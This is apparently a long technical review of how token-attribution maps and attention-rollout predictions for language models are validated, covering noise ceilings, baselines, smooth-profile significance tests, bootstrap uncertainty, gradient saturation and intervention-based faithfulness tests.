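The results for 2,048 tokens are more favourable to the rollout. In seven of the ten models, the lower limit for the flat profile is between 0.17 and 0.32, and the rollout's distance is below it in all seven. The limit is uninformative for Falcon-RW-7B, MPT-7B and BLOOM-7B1, because even attention-only rollout is less than 0.5 from their gradient profiles. These three include the two models in which fixed mixing was almost as good as the adaptive rollout.

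### How closely two measures of influence agree

The blank-out column roughly indicates the noise ceiling. Blank-out and gradients are both meant to measure influence, and their profiles are 0.06 apart on average, so a prediction 0.06 from the gradients would be as close to them as blank-out is. The adaptive rollout is 0.10 from both.

Herasimchyk and colleagues say that the rollout's errors are about as large as the disagreement between the two measures, gradients and blank-out. This is roughly right, but in every model except Falcon-RW-7B and MPT-30B, eight of the ten, the rollout is further from the gradients than blank-out is. The rollout is furthest from blank-out in Qwen2.5-72B, at 0.20, where gradients and blank-out are only 0.08 apart.

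How good the rollout looks depends heavily on the baseline. On FineWeb-Edu, the rollout covers 93% of the distance from attention-only rollout to the ceiling. If the flat profile's distance from the gradients is at its lower limit, the rollout covers about 31% of the distance from the flat profile to the ceiling.

The case for the rollout is stronger when blank-out is the reference. By the same calculation, the flat profile then has a mean distance of at least 0.14, and the rollout is below the limit in seven of the ten models.

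A gap of 0.06 between blank-out and gradients may come from sampling noise or from a real difference in what they measure. To separate the two, a researcher could compute the gradient profile on two halves of the corpus and compare the halves, since only noise would make them differ. Han and Kim did something similar in the heart study. They measured how much each prediction depended on the ventricle in two independent batches, A and B, and calculated

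reliability = Cov(A, B)/Var((A + B)/2)

The results ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, so little of the variation between patients was measurement noise.

Reliability also limits correlation. If two measures have reliabilities r₁ and r₂ and independent errors, their expected correlation is at most about √(r₁r₂). With reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.81, for example, the limit is 0.72, so a correlation of 0.65 would be close to the maximum. The formula is for Pearson correlation and is only approximate for rank correlation.

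### Why smooth profiles make rank correlation look significant

Standard significance tests for rank correlation treat every position as separate evidence. In a smooth corpus profile, the influence at position 100 is nearly the same as at position 101, so the second position adds almost no evidence. Two unrelated curves that both rise throughout the text have a rank correlation of 1, however many positions they cover.

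Neighbouring brain regions tend to have similar values, so researchers who compare brain maps have studied this problem in detail. Markello and Misic (2021) tested ten ways of generating null maps and found that those that ignore the similarity between neighbours consistently produced too many false positives. Those that preserve it did better but still produced too many.

NiSpace's *Null map performance*, a 2026 benchmark from a brain-mapping software project, generated pairs of unrelated smooth maps, computed their Spearman correlations, and tested them against shuffled maps. At a 5% threshold, 60–70% of the unrelated pairs were significant. Maps as smooth as real brain data had only about ten effective degrees of freedom (roughly, independent values), whether they covered 70 regions or 400.

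With 256 independent positions, a correlation of 0.12 is significant at the 5% level, but with ten degrees of freedom the threshold is about 0.58. Several correlations in the February position-bias table are below that, including one of 0.48 for the rollout without content. The figure of ten comes from brain maps, though, and a curve that simply falls and then rises may have even fewer degrees of freedom.

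The correlation still validly describes how similar two maps are. *Regional patterns of human cortex development correlate with underlying neurobiology* explains that the ordinary p-value, however, loses its meaning because it depends on how finely the map is divided. Going from 256 positions to 2,048 would make the p-value far smaller without making the theory any more likely to be right.

A better null keeps the smoothness but breaks the link between the two maps. *Spatial null models*, the companion page to Markello and Misic's study, describes several methods, including rotating the map over the surface of a sphere, and shuffling the values and then smoothing them until neighbours are about as similar as they were originally. For a text, the equivalent of rotation would be to slide the profile along and wrap the end round to the start. Sliding a U-shaped profile by half the text puts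 its peak in the middle, so this null tests whether the prediction has its peaks in the right places. It works for both W1 and rank correlation.

NiSpace found that all of these nulls produced too many false positives on very smooth maps, and corpus profiles may well be that smooth. The nulls also produced too many false positives on maps with no smoothness, where ordinary shuffling worked properly. Shuffling may therefore suit a single text whose influence is in isolated spikes, but not a corpus average.

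### High agreement on average, low agreement on each text

Averaging over a corpus can hide complete disagreement about individual texts. In this example, the prediction for each text is the correct profile for the other one:

| Profile | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text 1, reference | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Text 1, prediction | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
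| Text 2, reference | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Text 2, prediction | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average reference | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Average prediction | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

On each text, the Spearman correlation is −0.60 and the W1 is 0.37. The averages are U-shaped and identical, so their correlation is 1 and their W1 is 0.

If the researcher normalises each text's profile before averaging, the W1 between the averages cannot exceed the average W1 of the individual texts. Averaging can either raise or lower the rank correlation. Suppose two texts of two tokens each have reference profiles (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6), and predicted profiles (0.6, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9). The predictions rank the tokens correctly in both texts, but the average prediction, (0.35, 0.65), ranks them in the opposite order from the average reference, (0.65, 0.35).

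In the heart study, one model's attribution maps overlapped with the ventricle 3.55 times as much as chance would predict, averaged over patients. Han and Kim then tested whether a high overlap identified the patients for whom the model's prediction depended most on the ventricle. The probability that a patient with strong dependence had a higher overlap than a patient with weak dependence was 0.52, where chance would give 0.5. The high average was therefore almost no help in judging how much the prediction for any one patient depended on the ventricle.

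An average score can also be one that rarely occurs. In the DNA study, the mean recovery for the factor CTCF was 0.59, but on most sequences the map recovered nearly all of the motif or nearly none of it. Han and Kim therefore recommend also reporting the share of sequences that score above 0.5. For token maps, a histogram of the scores on individual texts would show such a split.

None of this is a flaw in a study that only makes claims about average profiles, such as the position-bias study.

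### Uncertainty from the choice of texts

A score from 1,000 texts would be slightly different with another 1,000. The usual way to estimate this uncertainty is the bootstrap, which draws texts from the sample at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. The researcher recalculates the score for each of many such samples and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap should draw whole texts rather than tokens or positions, because the scores within a text depend on one another.

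The interval can be very wide if a few texts have much larger gradients than the rest. In the earlier example, which averaged the raw scores (8, 2) and (0.1, 0.9), the first token's share of influence was 0.74. That share becomes 0.80 if the bootstrap draws the first text twice and 0.10 if it draws the second text twice. Herasimchyk and colleagues average raw scores in this way, so it would help to know how much their profiles depend on a few prompts.

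The main tables give W1 without confidence intervals. This hardly matters for the difference between 0.62 and 0.09, but it does for smaller ones, such as 0.14 for adaptive rollout and 0.15 for fixed mixing in BLOOM-7B1 at 2,048 tokens. The best check would be to apply both methods to the same bootstrap samples and report an interval for the difference, because much of the noise comes from the shared reference profile and would then affect both distances similarly.

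Maiorca and colleagues report an interval of about 0.003 on either side of 0.867, but it accounts only for the choice of documents. A different selection of models could change the result by more, since pairs of models from different laboratories, trained on different data, mostly had correlations between 0.55 and 0.87.

Sampling noise can only raise W1 when two profiles are truly identical, because a distance can't be negative. Two halves of the same corpus will therefore nearly always have a W1 slightly above 0. The rollout's W1 of 0.02 for MPT-30B might be close to a perfect match or clearly short of one. Comparing it with the W1 between two halves of the corpus would show which.

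### Uncertainty from text length

Baselines and ceilings for one text length may not apply to another. With only five tokens, a shuffled map has the right order once in 120 tries, and a Spearman correlation of at least 0.9 about once in 24. On a long text, chance would almost never produce such scores, but noise among the many unimportant tokens also makes them harder for a good method to reach.

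W1 changes with text length because the gradient profile used as the reference also changes. For MPT-30B on Wikipedia, the distance of attention-only rollout from the gradients rises from 0.65 at 256 tokens to 0.82 at 2,048, which suggests that the gradient profile moves towards the end of the text. The lower limit on a flat profile's distance therefore rises from 0.15 to 0.32. The adaptive rollout's distance more than triples, from 0.02 to 0.07, but the flat profile it has to beat also gets worse. For Qwen2.5-7B, the adaptive rollout's distance falls from 0.10 to 0.05 while the limit for the flat profile rises from 0.15 to 0.22, so the longer texts give much stronger evidence for the rollout.

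In the study of 67 models, the relation between document length and agreement between models varied with the kind of text. All of those comparisons used at most 2,048 tokens per document, and current models often read far longer texts. To apply any of these scores to such texts, researchers would have to measure the baseline and the ceiling again at that length.

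## Whether gradients are a fit reference, and what interventions add

A gradient measures how fast the output starts to change as a token's embedding changes. People who ask how much a token mattered usually want to know what the model would have predicted without it, or with a different token in its place. When the gradient doesn't reflect the effect of removing or replacing the token, a prediction of token importance can match the gradient profile closely and still be wrong about that effect. Randomisation tests don't rule this out, because a map can depend on the learned weights and still misjudge the effect of removing a token.

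### Saturation

Suppose part of a network detects a feature of one token, and the output is f(x) = tanh(x), where x is the strength of the feature. The function rises steeply near x = 0 and levels off near 1 as x grows.

| Feature strength x | Gradient | Gradient times input | Effect of setting x to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The stronger feature contributes about twice as much to the output, but its gradient is about 80 times smaller. This is called saturation. The output is already close to its limit, so making the feature slightly stronger or weaker barely changes the output.

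If a two-token text contains both features, with the stronger one first, and their contributions add up, the gradient profile is (0.01, 0.99) and the blank-out profile is (0.68, 0.32). The two profiles rank the tokens in opposite orders, and the W1 between them is 0.67. With gradients as the reference, a theory that perfectly predicted the effect of removal would score poorly on both rank correlation and W1.

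Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the slope over all the values between 0 and x, which gives exactly 0.46 and 1.00. Gradients and blank-out both fail on redundant tokens, though. If f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) and both inputs are 1, as when a text gives the same name twice, f stays at 1 if either input changes slightly or is removed. Both methods therefore give each token a score of 0, while integrated gradients give each 0.5. Agreement between gradients and blank-out can't rule out this kind of error.

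Saturation may matter less for corpus profiles. Gradients and blank-out were only 0.06 apart in the position-bias study, which suggests that saturation there doesn't depend strongly on position. Saturation could still distort the map of any one text.

### The norm or the product with the input

Suppose a token has the embedding (4, −3) and the gradient (3, 4). The gradient norm is 5, but gradient times input is 12 − 12 = 0. In a linear model, setting this embedding to zero would not change the output, but moving it in some other direction would.

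The gradient norm can overstate the effect of changing the wording, because the direction that changes the output most may not lead towards any real token. Gradient times input estimates the effect of removing the token, but saturation can make the estimate badly wrong.

Researchers also use the name "gradient times input" for different calculations. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) adds up the products across the embedding's dimensions, which gives 0 here. Liu and colleagues take the norm of the vector of products, which gives 17. So two papers that compare a map with gradient times input may use different references.

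### Which output, and which tokens

The logit of the predicted word seems a natural choice of output, but a token can raise it without making the word more likely. If z_v is the logit of word v and p_v its probability, the gradient of the predicted word's probability is

∂p_y/∂e_j = p_y (∂z_y/∂e_j − Σ_v p_v ∂z_v/∂e_j)

A token that raises every logit by the same amount has a large logit gradient and a probability gradient of zero. Herasimchyk and colleagues take gradients of the probability but measure the effect of blank-out on the logit, so some of the gap between their two profiles may come from this difference in output rather than from saturation.

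The probability also saturates when the model is confident. With two possible words, the formula reduces to p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between their logits. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. In a corpus average of raw scores, an uncertain prediction therefore counts about 25 times as much as a confident one with the same logit gradients, so the corpus profile mostly reflects texts where the model was unsure.

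Liu and colleagues choose which output to explain based on the question they want to answer. Their map for a single logit shows which tokens affect the score of one word. In one example using Llama 3.2, the maps trace "liberal" to "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South". This kind of map is less useful in translation, where many next words may be equally good and the researcher would have to pick one arbitrarily.

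The second map from Liu and colleagues explains the whole distribution. They use the curvature of the KL divergence between the original and changed distributions to find the direction in which moving the final vector changes the distribution fastest, then measure how strongly each token can push the vector that way. They use curvature because the gradient of the divergence is always zero at the starting point, where nothing has changed and the divergence is at its minimum. The third map explains the length of the final vector, which controls the model's confidence when the vector's direction is fixed.

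Liu and colleagues then tested which map best identifies tokens whose removal lowers the log-probability of the correct word. The best of their maps significantly beat the best older gradient method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. In all ten, that best map was the one for the whole distribution or the one for confidence, though neither uses the correct word. They suggest that tokens that change the whole distribution are also the ones that likely predictions depend on. But all the single-word methods in the test explain a logit, so the test doesn't show how well the gradient of the probability would have done, which is the reference in the position-bias study.

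Attribution maps are harder to interpret for generated text, because each generated token is an output at one step and an input at the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that a map has no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies the score to explain, what to hold fixed, the target output, the generation process, and which tokens can receive attribution.

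For example, a model might translate "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive attribution for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict "noir". If only the prompt can receive attribution, most of it goes to "black". Both maps are right, but someone who read the first as showing how the prompt influenced the answer might conclude that the prompt hardly mattered. In an experiment on 120 factual questions, Nguyen found that the model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%.

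Excluding the generated words affects W1 and rank correlation differently. With gradient norms, the prompt tokens keep the same raw scores and therefore the same order, but their shares of the total all rise, so the W1 distance from another profile can change. With integrated gradients, even the order can change, because holding the generated words fixed changes the points at which the method computes gradients.

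### What removal does to the model

Removing a token seems a more direct test than taking a gradient, but it produces a kind of text the model rarely saw in training. The output may change because the text is strange rather than because the token was important.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how strange such texts are to two versions of the small language model Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned to classify film reviews and one trained to follow instructions. They altered between 10% and 50% of the tokens in each text and counted a text as abnormal if the model found it less likely than 99% of the originals. The ranges cover three attribution methods for choosing the tokens, and for the last row also three editors:

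| Change to the text | Abnormal, fine-tuned model | Abnormal, instruction-following model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the tokens | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Replace them with an "unknown word" marker | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |
| Replace them with a mask marker | 0.0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Block attention to them | 0.0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Have another model rewrite them | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

Removal may still be unsafe for the fine-tuned model despite its low figures. Fine-tuning can make a model worse at detecting unnatural language, so its likelihoods may no longer reflect the problem. Blanking out a single token is also a much milder change than any of these.

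Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh therefore recommend rewriting the tokens. In their test, an editor model replaces the highest-scoring tokens to try to reverse the classifier's decision. With a better attribution method, the editor should succeed by changing fewer tokens. On film reviews, it had to change 29–36% of the tokens when guided by the fine-tuned model's gradient norms, against 43–46% when tokens were chosen at random. This supports using the gradient norm as a guide to the effects of real changes, at least in that model. For the instruction-following model, the gradient norm's advantage on film reviews was only 2 to 4 percentage points, and on news articles no method consistently beat random choices.

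Integrated gradients did about as badly as random choices when tested on film reviews with the fine-tuned model. That may be weak evidence against the method, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five points to approximate the integral. With five points, the saturated feature in the tanh example would score 0.70 instead of 1.00.

The filler can also decide which method wins. Liu and colleagues repeated their removal test with padding tokens, which normally fill unused space, in place of zero embeddings. Here are their results for two Gemma-3 models, with minus signs dropped so that a higher score means that the removals hurt the prediction more:

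| Model and task | Filler | Integrated gradients | Map for confidence | Map for whole distribution | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, translation | zeros | 1.34 | 0.99 | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| 4B, translation | padding | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 1B, last word of a passage | zeros | 0.69 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| 1B, last word of a passage | padding | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Changing the filler moved integrated gradients from clearly best to worst of the three methods on the larger Gemma model, and removed a large gap on the smaller one. The Llama and Qwen results were more stable, and one of Liu and colleagues' maps was best or tied for best in all 12 combinations with padding. But a researcher who used only one filler on Gemma could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which map was more faithful.

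### Predicting what happens when attention changes

A theory can also predict how influence will change after someone alters the model. Such a prediction tests the theory harder than matching an existing profile does, because nobody can fit the theory to a result that doesn't exist yet.

Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied the output of every attention layer by β = 0.8 or β = 1.2 in six models, using 1,024 prompts for each. To predict the new profile, they replaced the attention output a with βa in their formula for λ, the share of the signal that comes through attention, and left the rest of the rollout unchanged. For example, if r and a are perpendicular, with lengths 4 and 3, λ falls from 0.40 to 0.33 when β = 0.8. Less influence then moves back through the text, so the last tokens should gain some influence and the first should lose some.

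The predictions were about changes in the share of influence on the first 26 tokens and on the last 26. With two values of β and six models, there were 24 predictions, and all had the right direction. In four cases, the 95% confidence interval for the measured change included zero.

The sizes were much less accurate. These are the changes in the last 26 tokens' share at β = 0.8, in percentage points:

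| Model | Predicted | Measured | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM-7B1 | +8.44 | +2.31 | 1.99 to 2.62 |
| MPT-7B | +8.92 | +1.61 | 0.46 to 2.81 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | +5.99 | +0.17 | −0.48 to 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +5.30 | +2.21 | 1.07 to 3.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | +7.02 | +2.28 | 1.32 to 3.30 |
| SmolLM3-3B | +9.55 | +0.91 | 0.03 to 1.98 |

On average, the measured change was about a fifth of the predicted one. Herasimchyk and colleagues explain that the intervention also changes later vectors and attention weights, while the prediction keeps the original ones. For example, the residual signal r contains the outputs of earlier attention layers, which the intervention also shrinks, but the prediction uses r from the unmodified model. If r had shrunk by the same proportion as a, λ wouldn't have changed.

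Getting all 24 directions right is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any theory with a residual term would predict that weaker attention leaves more influence near the end, and the four predictions for each model are closely related. The result counts against attention-only rollout, which keeps λ at 1 for every β and so predicts no change. It gives little support to the particular values of λ, because those determine the sizes of the changes and the result tests only their directions.

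The measured profiles are still gradient profiles. The experiment changes the model and not the text, so it tests whether rollout can predict gradients in a new situation, not whether gradients predict the effect of changing a token.

### Predicting what happens when a token changes

In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) measured the effect of replacing a token and used that as the reference. Most of their prompts were artificial lookup tasks, with records such as "river: M" scattered through ordinary prose and a question about one of the records. The rest were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In each of 576 prompts, they chose 12 tokens and replaced each with a similar one, for example a letter with another letter. They did this twice for each token, using a different replacement each time, and averaged the sizes of the two changes in the model's output. For the lookup tasks, they measured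 the change in the model's preference for its answer. For the Wikipedia questions, they measured the change in the answer's log-probability.

Their method treats attention as a network of electrical resistors. A connection between two positions has conductance

c = ½ (attention weight + 1 if the positions are the same)

and resistance 1/c. A path goes from an input token through every layer to the answer position, and its resistance is the sum of the resistances along it. A token's score is 1 divided by the resistance of its best path. If the answer position attends to a token with weight 0.4 in one layer, that step has resistance 5, while a step that stays in place has between 1 and 2. In a three-layer network, the best path for this token therefore has a resistance of at most 9. A token that gets a weight of only 0.05 in each layer has a resistance above 40 if its only paths go directly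 to the answer.

Rollout and attention flow combine many paths, which strongly favours early tokens. In a 28-layer network, there are 28 possible paths to the answer from the token just before it, but about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 places back. In 383 of 384 prompts on Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the 12 tokens exactly from earliest to latest, regardless of the words.

The resistance scores had average Spearman correlations of 0.52 to 0.68 with the replacement effects across nine sets of prompts. The correlations for token distance, rollout and attention flow never exceeded 0.37. Jin and colleagues fixed the comparison rule before measuring the effects in these prompts, and their method did better in all 27 planned comparisons.

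The two replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71, which gives a rough estimate of the noise ceiling. For a fair comparison, the scores should also be compared with a single replacement. That correlation was 0.48 to 0.63, or 77–96% of the correlation between the two replacements.

Much of this success comes from separating relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. On the artificial tasks, marking the tokens in the relevant records would give a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than the resistance scores reach. Among the remaining tokens, the resistance scores had correlations of only 0.19 to 0.33, though the effects there were small and noisy. On the Wikipedia questions, the resistance scores had higher correlations than marking the answer and the question's words, with 0.68 versus 0.61 for Qwen3 and 0.67 versus 0.60 for Llama.

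Gradients were a poor substitute for replacement. On the artificial tasks, gradient times input correlated with the effects of replacement at 0.18 to 0.33. When Jin and colleagues used two gradient-based measures as the reference instead, rollout matched or beat the resistance scores on two of the seven artificial sets, so anyone who validated the methods only against gradients could have preferred rollout for those models.

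These results don't refute the position-bias study. The rollout here uses equal mixing in every layer instead of the measured λ, and the position-bias study uses gradient norms, which may behave differently from gradient times input. Jin and colleagues describe the replacement effects as nearly independent of position because the effects' rank correlation with closeness to the answer was between −0.19 and 0.12. But a symmetrical U-shape, where influence falls and then rises again, would also give a rank correlation near zero. Twelve hand-picked tokens per prompt are also too few to show how influence varies across a whole text.

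### Predicting the removal of several tokens at once

Replacing tokens one at a time can't reveal redundancy. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead remove random groups of tokens or sentences and check whether a map predicts the results. Their main measure is the linear datamodeling score. If f(v) is the probability of the original response when the model sees only the parts of the text selected by v, and τ_i is the map's score for part i, then

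LDS = ρ( f(v), Σ_i τ_i v_i )

where v_i is 1 for a part that stays and 0 for a part that goes, and ρ is Spearman's correlation over many random selections.

For example, suppose a map gives three sentences scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1:

| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Probability of the response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

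The map puts only the first two selections in the wrong order, so the score is 0.8.

The linear datamodeling score is also a rank correlation, but its reference is the measured effects of removal instead of another map. It ranks selections of tokens instead of individual tokens, so the sizes of the scores matter. If three sentences have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, keeping the first should work better than keeping the other two, whose scores add up to 0.4. If the scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the order is the same, but keeping the first should work worse than keeping the other two. The linear datamodeling score can therefore differ between two maps that have a perfect rank correlation with each other. Like rank correlation between maps, it doesn't account for where the tokens are in the text.

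Cohen-Wang and colleagues also introduce AT2, a method that multiplies each attention head's weights by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. They trained it on 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After training, it can score a new text without further removals.

AT2 consistently beat both the gradient norm and a plain average of attention weights on this score, and on a test that removes the five highest-scoring parts. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many removals for each new text. The comparison with gradients somewhat favors AT2, since it was trained on removals like those used in the test. Training and test both remove tokens by blocking attention to them, the method that made 63–81% of texts abnormal for Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's instruction-following model. AT2 may therefore have learned to predict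 some of the side effects of blocking attention.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran one check that doesn't depend on reproducing the model's original response. For questions that require information from two passages, they kept only the highest-scoring passages, and the model's answers became more accurate. AT2 improved accuracy more than the average attention weights or linear models fitted to 32 removals per question. A map could help here without being very precise, because it only has to separate useful passages from distractions.

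### Tests of faithfulness also disagree

The choice of intervention-based test matters because different tests can favour different maps. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, a 2023 workshop paper, found such disagreement between tests on models that classify tabular data.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) had already found disagreement and proposed a way to choose between tests. It defines a test's diagnosticity as the probability that the test scores the more faithful of two maps higher. Since nobody knows which of two real maps is more faithful, the comparison uses random maps as the unfaithful ones. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best by this measure. Comprehensiveness removes the highest-scoring tokens and checks how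 much the output changes, while sufficiency keeps only those tokens and checks how little it changes. However, random maps are easy to recognise, so a test that does this well may still be poor at choosing between two reasonable maps.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in newer versions of both tests. These versions keep or remove each word at random, with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more words in the sufficiency test. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most gradient methods kept about 20. Random scores did better on sufficiency, at 0.13 against 0.09, simply because the model saw more of the review.

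Their remedy raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. This doesn't change how the words rank by score. They tested nine methods on five datasets, averaging over many shares. With the remedy, random scores came last on sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness still favour different methods after this correction. Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduce in the same paper, combines gradients with attention. It ranked first of nine methods on comprehensiveness for both models, but seventh on sufficiency. Across the nine methods, average scores on the two tests have a Spearman correlation of 0.46 for Llama and −0.34 for Mistral (a calculation not in their paper). Some of the disagreement may be noise, because most of Mistral's averages are close together and one dataset with unusually high values dominates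 Llama's comprehensiveness average.

Nguyen reports a similar conflict between completeness and tests that change the input. Completeness requires attribution scores to add up to the total change in the output.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that researchers may share a general idea of faithfulness but specify it differently for different purposes, and that most of these conflicts don't come from measurement error. Someone who wants the shortest passage that supports an answer needs sufficiency, while someone who wants to find everything that affected the answer needs comprehensiveness. Checking whether two measures converge makes sense only when both are meant to measure the same thing. By that argument, a gradient map and a removal map can have a low agreement score without either being wrong, because the gradient map describes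 small changes and the removal map describes a large one.
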